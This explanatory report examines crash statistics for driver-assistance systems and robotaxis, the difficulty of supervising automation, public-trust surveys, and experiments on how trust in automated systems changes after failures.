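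Road type caused most trouble in Tesla's older figures for Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose that cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that assistance makes no difference at all. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways but only 40% of manual miles are, then:

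assisted driving: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 crashes per million miles

manual driving: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68 crashes per million miles

Assisted driving looks 59% safer than unassisted driving, though the two are equally dangerous on any given road. In a 2024 reanalysis, Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published Autopilot crash rates for the amount of motorway driving. According to Cicchino's summary, Goodall found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

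Tesla now reports crash rates separately for highways and other roads. National crash rates aren't available in that form, so Tesla estimates the split from its own manually driven cars. This is an improvement, but the estimate assumes that Tesla owners divide their driving and their crashes between highways and other roads much as other Americans do.

A better comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas that people drive manually with emergency features active. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, over nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. On highways the reduction was about 45%, according to EVwire. This comparison avoids the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by whether a car was towed, and it avoids most of the difference in the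 age of the cars.

Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving can't correct for drivers' decisions about when to use the system. If a driver turns FSD off in heavy rain, her most dangerous miles count as manual driving. A crash may also count as manual if she takes over shortly before it. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier, and she takes over but hits another car eight seconds later, Tesla counts a manual crash. Reclassifying a few crashes can change the result considerably. If FSD and manual driving each have 20 crashes over the same distance, but four of the FSD crashes are counted as manual, the figures become 16 and 24, and FSD appears to crash a third less often.

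The senators also object that Tesla's count relies on data sent automatically from the car, so it can miss a crash that destroys the transmitter. This is a serious problem for the comparison with the national average, but it matters less for the comparison between Teslas, because the transmitter can also fail in a crash during manual driving.

Tesla's European figures look even better. EVwire reports no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles with FSD between April and July 2026, compared with 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving. At the manual rate, we would expect 8.6 collisions over the FSD distance, and the probability of seeing none would be about 0.02%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the customers had used the system for less than four months, when they may have been watching it closely, and they still chose when to turn it on. Nobody outside Tesla had checked the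 numbers, so zecar advised caution.

Tesla could settle much of this with an experiment. It could enable FSD for a random half of the new owners who want it, wait several months, and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was on at the time. At the European manual rate of 0.33 highway collisions per million miles, each group would need to drive roughly 670 million highway miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in collisions. For comparison, Tesla says its manually driven American cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year.

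Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who had marked up video from the cars, and seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them (Carrier Management, 2026; Electrek). "We have all seen it fail," one said. The labellers know what the failures look like, but watching selected videos is a poor way to learn how often the system fails. Tesla's statistics don't show the full failure rate either, because they leave out every failure that a driver corrected in time.

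### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising automation in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that they couldn't automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People monitor badly, because even a motivated person can't watch for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over is also difficult, because the operator has had little practice and doesn't know what the machine was doing just before it failed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

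A commuter in a Level 2 car is in some ways better off than a plant operator, because she probably still drives by hand on other roads and so keeps some of her skill. But an operator often has minutes to work out what has gone wrong, and she may have two seconds. If she has been reading a message, she has to find out in that time whether there is a lorry in the next lane. She may also get no warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, calls such cases "silent" failures, in which only the driver's watchfulness can prevent a crash.

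The number of dangerous situations depends on how often the system fails and on how often the driver misses a failure:

unhandled failures = system failures × probability that the driver misses one

All the figures in this table are invented for illustration:

| | System failures per million miles | Chance that the driver misses one | Unhandled failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 5% | 5 |
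| Ten times better, driver equally attentive | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Ten times better, driver less attentive | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Twenty times better, driver not watching at all | 5 | 100% | 5 |

With the original system, the driver has to correct a failure every 10,000 miles and catches 95 out of 100. After a tenfold improvement, she has to correct one only every 100,000 miles, which could be several years of driving. Unhandled failures become more frequent than before if her chance of missing one rises above 50%, and at 60% they are 20% more frequent.

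The last row shows the limit of this effect. The driver can't miss more than every failure, so with these figures any improvement of more than twentyfold makes the car safer however little she watches. The danger is greatest when the system is good enough that she stops watching but not good enough to drive without her. A Level 2 system can stay in that range for years, and the driver can't tell from experience when it has left.

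The table also leaves out the mistakes that the system prevents. If the commuter sometimes drifts out of her lane when she drives by hand, lane centring may prevent more crashes than her inattention causes. A car with good driver monitoring may also keep her attention well above 60%. Finding out how far attention really falls requires studying drivers on the road.

### What drivers do when the system is on

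Cicchino cites several studies in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving, and looked away from the road more often and for longer, when assistance was on. One of them, by Morando and colleagues (2021), analysed where Tesla drivers looked before and after disengaging Autopilot. Recordings of where drivers look are better evidence than drivers' own accounts, because people are poor judges of how long they look at a phone.

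A long glance away from the road carries different risks with assistance than without it. If a driver who is steering by hand looks down for two seconds, the car may drift out of its lane. Lane centring will probably prevent that, but the driver is no better prepared for something the system fails to recognise. Because she looks down more often with assistance, she is also more likely to be looking down when it appears. Drivers also tend to use assistance on easy stretches of motorway, where they might look away more in any case, so a fair comparison has to use manual driving on the same kind of road and in similar traffic.

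Cicchino also cites Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that misuse is common in the safety-critical events that happen with these systems on. That is worrying, but it doesn't prove that misuse causes the events, because misuse may be just as common in ordinary driving with the same systems.

Attention reminders change drivers' behaviour, but not always as their designers want. IIHS researchers reported in 2024 that volunteers who drove with Autopilot for about a month learned to respond to its reminders before the warnings escalated, but kept doing other things between reminders.

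Surveys suggest that some owners don't try to supervise the system. IIHS questioned regular users of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot, who said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. Many treated their cars as self-driving, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. The three systems had different rules for drivers. Super Cruise, for example, allowed them to take their hands off the wheel, while Autopilot did not.

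Interviews help to explain why people misuse these systems. For a study published in 2023, Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed the 103 Tesla users mentioned earlier, who drove with Autopilot or the beta version of FSD. According to Mukherjee and colleagues' summary, participants said that drivers could easily get around the check for hands on the wheel. Nordhoff and colleagues blamed the design more than reckless individuals, because drivers couldn't see how the system made its decisions and so had trouble predicting when it would fail. But that is a weak excuse for drivers who got around the check, since they understood it well enough to do so.

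Professional safety drivers, whom companies employ to supervise automated cars during testing, behave quite differently. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews by Chu and colleagues (2023) with 26 of these drivers. They learned the system's weaknesses from one another and took over early, braking or steering before a problem developed. Supervision was their job, and they expected the car to make mistakes. But their early takeovers hid defects that the engineers might otherwise have noticed.

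Some owners hardly use driver assistance. In a field trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, one driver had it on for 65% of motorway miles and another for 0.2%. Drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it. Low use doesn't necessarily mean distrust, since some owners may never have learned how to turn the system on.

None of this research measures how common misuse is among all drivers. People who agree to have a camera in their car may behave better than usual, at least at first. Nordhoff's interviewees were willing to talk at length about their Teslas, so they were probably more enthusiastic than the average owner. Many field trials have a few dozen drivers at most, so one or two heavy phone users can change the result.

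The systems have also changed since the studies. The Nissans and BMWs in the crash studies had early designs that required hands on the wheel, and Nordhoff and colleagues did their interviews before Tesla's December 2023 recall. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise, a hands-free system Ford introduced in 2021, now stays engaged eight times longer than its first version did. Ford counts this as progress, and it makes driving more comfortable, but it also gives drivers far less practice at looking up and steering, which they had to do each time the old version disengaged.

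## What surveys say about public trust

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, so researchers can't learn much about public trust by watching passengers. They mostly rely on surveys, in which they usually ask people how comfortable, safe or afraid they would feel in such a car. Only a few surveys include a question about whether people think driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

### Stated comfort in 2026

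The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who chose "not at all". Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. The result was similar in a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March, in which about 25% said they would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*).

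Cox Automotive, the company behind the car-shopping site Autotrader, published more favourable figures in autumn 2026. According to Scripps News, 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis. This is consistent with Pew's findings, because someone can be open to trying a robotaxi and still expect to be nervous in it. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports Cox's finding that 61% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi were not comfortable in a car without a human driver, and that 64% would want the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. People who want that margin may turn down a car that they believe drives as well as a person.

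Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter federal rules, commissioned an online poll of 2,023 adults from 4 to 8 March. According to its press release, carried by AI Online (2026), 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 42% were very concerned. The figures for large lorries were similar, at 83% and 39%, so the 81% is a poor measure of distrust in driverless cars specifically. In the same poll, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

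Attitudes vary widely between countries. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a YouGov poll that asked people in eight countries how comfortable they would feel riding in a self-driving car. In Britain 73% said they would be uncomfortable, compared with 63% in the United States, 44% in Singapore and 41% in Poland. The cars' safety record can't explain this ranking. Poles were more comfortable than Americans, although most of the published evidence comes from American streets, and robotaxi companies received their London licences only in August 2026. In a 31-country Ipsos study (2026), an average of 36% of people said they would feel safe and 36% unsafe.

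### Why Pew found 5% had ridden and Cox found 18%

Surveys differ even on how many Americans have been in a driverless car. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 American citizens, and a Gallup poll described by James in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* also give figures.

| Survey | When | Asked about | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | May 2026 | A driverless car | 4% |
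| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | A driverless car | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | An autonomous vehicle | 7% |
| Gallup, in James | October 2025 | A driverless car | 10% |
| Cox, in Scripps News | Published autumn 2026 | A robotaxi | 18% |

The Cox survey is the most recent, but growth in ridership can't explain the gap. An increase from 5% to 18% of American adults would be about 35 million people in about seven months, or more than a million first-time riders a week. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week in January. Even if that number had doubled immediately and every ride had carried one first-time rider, the total would have fallen short.

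Going by the wording of the questions, the robotaxi figure should have been the lower one, because a robotaxi is only one kind of driverless car. Some respondents may also have counted a trip in a friend's Tesla with driver assistance switched on, but that mistake is easier to make when the question is about "a driverless car", so it should have raised the driverless-car figure more.

That leaves the sample as the most likely explanation. Pew draws on a panel that it recruits at random, mostly by post. Neither Scripps News nor Marketplace reports how Cox found its respondents, but a sample with too many young, well-paid city dwellers would contain too many riders. YouGov recruits volunteers online and found only 4%, so that method doesn't have to produce a high figure. A local survey also makes 18% look too high for the whole country. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless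 Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had recently used a driverless ride service.

Careless answers distort survey results more when few respondents have had the experience they are asked about. If 1% of Pew's respondents who had never ridden in a driverless car mistakenly said they had, about one in five of its apparent "riders" would be non-riders. The real difference in comfort between riders and everyone else would then be larger than Pew measured.

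### Riders and non-riders

In Pew's survey, 40% of riders but only 5% of non-riders chose "extremely" or "very" comfortable when asked how they would feel in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala also counted people who were somewhat comfortable, and found 72% and 21% respectively. They conclude that experience "strongly shapes attitudes". It may, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to book a ride.

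Riders differ from non-riders. In Batur and Pendyala's data, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The figure was 12.8% for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% for those over 64. J.D. Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) describes robotaxi riders as "new-tech adopters". Researchers can adjust for age and education, but few surveys measure how curious or cautious people were before their first ride.

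Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so riding seems to make at least some people more comfortable. Pew's figures imply that among 100 adults there are 5 riders, 2 of them very comfortable, and 93 non-riders, about 5 of them very comfortable. (The other two adults weren't sure or didn't answer.) If riding changed nobody's mind, about two in seven of the people who were already very comfortable would have ridden, compared with about one in thirty of everyone else. That is hard to believe when robotaxis were running in only a few cities. In YouGov's poll three months later, just 19% of Americans thought driverless taxis were available where they lived. Comfortable people may be concentrated in those places, and some will have ridden while travelling, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

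Comparing cities avoids part of the problem, since hardly anyone chooses where to live based on robotaxis. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reports a 2024 J.D. Power study in which 76% of riders were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general population. Kothari reports that 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Seeing the cars every day may reassure people who never ride in one. But companies may also choose to launch in cities whose residents already like new technology.

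In Cox's survey, 83% of riders said that their perception of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride. This is some evidence of learning, but riders may not remember their earlier opinions accurately, and the figure covers only people who were willing to ride.

None of these surveys questioned the same people before and after a first ride, and none assigned rides at random. A randomised study would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people in Phoenix who had never used a robotaxi, and ask how comfortable they would feel in one and whether they think it crashes more or less often than a human driver. They would give a random half vouchers for robotaxi rides, and the other half vouchers of equal value for ordinary taxis, so that gratitude for a gift wouldn't bias the result. Three months later they would ask everyone the same questions, including people who never used their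 vouchers.

Suppose 60% of the robotaxi group took a ride and 10% of the other group did so at their own expense, and that 30% of the first group and 20% of the second ended up comfortable. The vouchers would have raised comfort by 10 percentage points and riding by 50. If the vouchers worked only by getting people into the cars, the effect on those who rode because of them would be:

(30% − 20%) / (60% − 10%) = 20 percentage points

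About 300 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. The study still couldn't show how a ride would affect people who refuse even a free one, and in Pew's survey 43% of adults were not at all comfortable with the idea.

### Jobs, inequality and other objections

People can also oppose driverless cars for reasons unrelated to how well the cars drive. In YouGov's American poll, which let respondents select several disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose job losses for human drivers and 59% chose technical malfunctions. About half chose the lack of human assistance. Auto Express reports that in Britain more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs.

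Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, studied these worries using answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* reports that about 85% expected driverless cars to cause job losses. About 46% thought widespread use would widen the income gap, and about 6% thought it would narrow it. More than 62% said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in one. The article appeared in 2026 but doesn't give the year of the survey. The sample differs from Pew's 2026 sample and may well come from a survey about driverless cars that Pew ran in 2021, before Waymo had driven most of its miles.

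In that study, people with more education, more income or more awareness of automated vehicles were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. Better information about crash rates might therefore increase ridership without reducing political opposition. A taxi driver could trust a Waymo to drive more safely than he does and still vote to keep it out of his city because he fears losing his job.

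CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* reports a survey in which 53% of Americans said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi, and 42% said they would still refuse if someone assured them it was 100% safe. Some of the 42% presumably have other objections. Others may reasonably doubt the assurance, since no car is 100% safe.

### Has trust risen with the evidence?

If trust is merely lagging behind the cars' safety record, it should rise as the record grows. The longest series of surveys comes from AAA, the American motoring organisation, which has asked drivers for about a decade whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* reports that three-quarters were afraid in both 2016 and early 2017. The share fell to 63% in late 2017 and rose to 73% in 2018 after several widely reported crashes,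 according to Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. It was 55% in 2022 and 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet, and 61% in 2025, according to KQAK's *AAA*.

Fewer drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in 2025 than in 2016, but drivers don't seem to have steadily learned to trust them. In AAA's surveys, as reported by Kelley Blue Book, the share who would trust a self-driving car was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. AAA surveyed only 888 people in 2025, so sampling error alone could explain the difference between 15% and 13%.

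The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has better data on trends, from surveys of about 2,000 people a year from a randomly recruited panel. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels of automation, then said how much they would trust each one "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". The analysis covers licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding of the levels. The foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 and comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell.

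Those trends don't match the crash evidence, which is strong for Waymo's Level 4 cars and unconvincing for Level 2. Drivers may be giving Level 2 credit for the emergency braking that usually comes with it. Level 5 cars don't exist, so low trust in them doesn't contradict any crash record. The foundation's last survey, in the summer of 2025, also predates a large part of Waymo's mileage. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of Americans were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025, and another YouGov poll found 32% in May 2026. The increase is slightly more than sampling error would explain, but two polls don't establish a trend.

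The best evidence that many people underestimate driverless cars comes from another question in YouGov's May poll: "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" Only 7% chose a driverless car, while 65% chose a car with an ordinary human driver. If respondents were thinking of Waymo in the cities where it operates, most of them were probably wrong. But the question was about driverless cars in general, including those of companies that don't publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. YouGov also didn't tell respondents about crash records before asking, and many people may never have seen one.

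Pollsters could find out how much this matters by telling a random half of respondents about Waymo's crash record, including who collected the data and in which cities, before asking the same question. If far more of the informed half chose the driverless car, much of the distrust would come from not having heard the evidence. If the two halves answered almost alike, publishing more crash statistics would probably do little to increase trust.

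## Experiments on how trust grows, falls and recovers

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when a machine fails and ask the same people about their trust before and after. The surveys of robotaxi riders did neither. But most of the experiments involve a few dozen people, many of them students, and failures that hurt nobody. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether trust rises or falls than of how much it would change after a frightening moment on a real road.

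### Ways to measure trust

If the commuter's car brakes late for a lorry in a driving simulator, a researcher can study how this affects her trust by asking her, tracking her eyes, timing how quickly she takes the wheel, or letting her choose whether the car drives the next stretch.

Asking is simplest, but the answer depends on the question. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people an automated aid for a memory task and made it right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust on a slider after every trial and filled in two standard questionnaires at the end:

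| Aid's reliability | Slider after the last trial | 12-item questionnaire | 8-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

People with the 80% aid scored 17 points higher on the slider than people with the 70% aid, but less than 4 points higher on the 12-item questionnaire. One likely reason is that the questionnaire also covers things like the aid's integrity, and people learn little about that from a few more correct answers.

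Eye tracking doesn't depend on how questions are worded, but drivers who look away from the road don't necessarily trust the car. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers in a study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) directed 41% of their gaze at the road when the car drove itself and 75% when they drove by hand. In Cai and colleagues' own simulator experiment, 34 drivers of a Level 3 car looked at a tablet for long periods while the automation was on. The tablet displayed upcoming roadworks and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings, so a nervous driver who kept checking whether the car had noticed the roadworks would also have looked away from the road.

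Takeovers are just as ambiguous. If the commuter takes the wheel late, she may have trusted the car or been absorbed in a film. In the conceptual paper *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) points out that a person can willingly hand over the driving but be unable to resume it, or distrust the car but be able to take over.

The choice of who drives next directly measures reliance, but people also consider their own skill when they choose. Earlier research summarised by Yang and colleagues found that operators use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The commuter might let the car park, even if she thinks it mediocre, because she parks badly herself.

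Perceived risk matters too. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive a simulated Level 3 car through a city with construction zones. The automation never made a mistake, but the researchers didn't tell the drivers this. At junctions, drivers rated their trust, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100, and they could switch the automation on or off at any time. The researchers fitted a model to each person, with personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. In the model, a driver uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold.

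The trust threshold alone explained when six drivers switched. Perceived risk alone explained it for three, trust and risk together for two, and trust and workload together for one. No threshold explained when the other four switched. So a driver may report high trust and still take over in a construction zone because an accident seems more likely there. Among the drivers whom the model fitted best, trust also tended to fall in the construction zones, although the car handled every one correctly.

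These results come from very few people, and the model often predicted badly. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half, it was right more than 80% of the time for four of the seven drivers, but only about 40% of the time for two others. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), a follow-up with 20 drivers, combined occasional ratings with the record of when each driver used the automation. This method predicted use up to a minute ahead better than two simpler or more standard methods did. A car could use such an estimate to warn a trusting driver earlier, but it would have to keep asking her how much she trusts it.

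### The pasteurising plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the first experiments to follow trust from one trial to the next, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. According to Yang and colleagues, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

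Trust also had inertia. Lee and Moray could predict it from the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. In a second experiment, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's standing preference for automatic or manual control explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Those figures therefore don't measure the effect of trust alone.

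Muir and Moray published two more experiments with a simulated plant in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Later replications found that dependability mattered most from the start, whereas Muir and Moray had found that trust rests at first on faith and only later on the machine's dependability and predictability.

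The finding most relevant to Level 2 cars is that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Lee likewise found that they checked untrusted automation more often. This is mostly sensible in a plant, where an operator has several machines to watch and should spend her time on the ones she doubts. But a Level 2 driver has only one machine to watch, and she has to watch it constantly however much she trusts it.

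People may treat machines differently from colleagues in this respect. *The dynamics of trust* compared automated and human partners in a similar task and found the same relationship between trust and handing over work, but it was weaker with human partners.

### What one failure costs

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults each. Yang and colleagues wanted to show participants many more, and to separate the machine's performance from the final result. Their participants looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they chose on their own, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust.

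Six combinations occurred often enough to analyse:

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. The difference between the sizes of the two changes had a Cohen's d of 0.62 to 0.66. Cohen's d is the average difference divided by its typical spread between people, which lets researchers compare differences across experiments. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

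Participants also judged the aid partly by whether their own final answer was right. When they started with the right answer and the aid wrongly contradicted them, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own (d = 0.36). If drivers react in the same way, a commuter who brakes in time for a lorry that her car missed will lose less trust in the car than if she had crashed, although the car's failure was the same. Drivers who are good at catching failures may therefore learn too little from them.

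Correct advice raised trust more among people who had first got the answer wrong than among people who already knew it (d = 0.53). That is reasonable if people care about how much the aid helps them, but the aid was equally accurate in both cases.

### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple formula for how trust changes with experience. It uses two running totals:

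trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds to a, and each failure adds to b. Both totals start at positive values that represent the person's expectations before the first trip. Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. In the following example, both totals start at 1, a faultless trip adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 20 to b. The weights are invented for illustration.

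| | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After 50 faultless trips | 51 | 1 | 0.98 |
| After one failure | 51 | 21 | 0.71 |
| After 348 more faultless trips | 399 | 21 | 0.95 |

The commuter makes 200 motorway trips a year, so she needs about 21 months to get back to 0.95 and about five years (1,020 faultless trips) to get back to 0.98.

If a failure counted no more than a success, her trust would fall only to 51/53, or 0.96, which is also a reasonable estimate of the share of trips the car completes without a fault. Dropping to 0.71 is not necessarily irrational, though. A failure that nearly kills her should influence her decision to use the car far more than one ordinary trip does, and a weight of 20 could represent that. But the model treats all failures alike, whether the car misses an exit or drives at a barrier.

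To test the model, Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones that searched for threats and were right 70% to 90% of the time. They predicted each person's later trust ratings from a few early ones and the data from the other 38 people. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than with two earlier models. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. The researchers sorted participants into three groups: Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the model closely; oscillators, whose trust swung up and down; and disbelievers, whose trust stayed low.

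The formula is also a reason for some caution about the popular idea that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Trust changes in proportion to how far it can still move, and at 0.75 it can fall by 0.75 but rise by only 0.25. Someone at that level who weights successes and failures equally will therefore lose three times as much trust from a failure as she gains from a success. So the threefold difference in the memory experiment is roughly what we would expect from people with fairly high trust and no special sensitivity to failure.

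Better evidence of extra sensitivity is where trust settles. If a machine succeeds with probability r, and successes and failures have weights s and f, trust eventually approaches:

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

With equal weights, this equals r. In the memory experiment, trust ended below the aid's reliability in all three groups: 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If trust had settled by then and people used the slider as a probability scale, a failure counted between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the result is far below 20. People have little to lose from a wrong hint about a picture, though, so failures could well carry more weight in a car.

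Another limitation is that the order of events doesn't affect the totals. If the commuter's car fails once and drives fifty times without a fault, her modelled trust is 0.71 whether the failure happened on the first trip or yesterday. Most people would probably mind yesterday's failure more.

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, so reports from others may affect their trust more than their own trips do. *TIP* (2023) extends the model to include such reports. When a teammate reports how much she trusts a robot, the listener compares her report with his own previous trust and then updates his trust. The model assumes that teammates report truthfully, which is reasonable for a rescue team but not for advertising.

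### A malfunction on a simulated motorway

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University suggest that trust in a car can recover much faster than in the invented example. In the first, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), 31 people rode in a Level 3 car on a motorway while playing Tetris on a tablet. The car overtook other vehicles by itself, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

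In that group, trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the next faultless overtaking manoeuvre. The dip and recovery were clear for such a small group (partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation an effect explains from 0 to 1, was 0.51). By the last manoeuvre, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as people who hadn't (5.99 and 5.72), and the difference was well within what chance could produce.

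Trust may have recovered quickly because the malfunction was mild. The car handled its own failure, and every participant had already seen a similar stop in a practice drive. The experiment didn't test how trust would change after a more dangerous malfunction, such as the car steering towards a lorry.

Requests to take over also reduced trust, although a Level 3 car is designed to make them when it reaches its limits. The first request lowered trust temporarily. After a second one, near the end, trust fell and kept falling in both groups. Among people who had seen no malfunction, it dropped from 5.72 to 5.02, close to its level before the main drive. A car that correctly hands back control may therefore earn less trust than one that keeps driving past its limits.

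In the second experiment, with 47 people, Kraus et al. removed the takeover requests and varied what people knew beforehand. Half of them learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. The rest heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. These are the ratings of the two groups whose car then malfunctioned:

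| | Before the malfunction | Just after | After another manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little advance information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Detailed information and practice (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust showed the familiar dip in the uninformed group but no significant dip in the informed group. Because the groups were so small, this is weak evidence that the information made a difference. The informed group also received both an explanation and practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

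In this experiment, people who heard about the glare trusted the car about as much before the main drive as those who didn't (5.19 and 5.33). This may reassure carmakers who worry that telling customers about failures will put them off, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest loss of trust. But people who had just learned of a new way for the car to fail should perhaps have trusted it a little less, so their trust may have been poorly calibrated.

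### Do people abandon machines that make mistakes?

The best-known evidence that people are less willing to use a machine after seeing it make mistakes comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well MBA students had done. They chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, who was often themselves. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's.

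A robotaxi company could face the same problem. A person who watches a Waymo hesitate at a junction may prefer a human driver who makes more frequent and more serious mistakes. But the experiment was about forecasts, and the participants risked losing a bonus rather than being injured.

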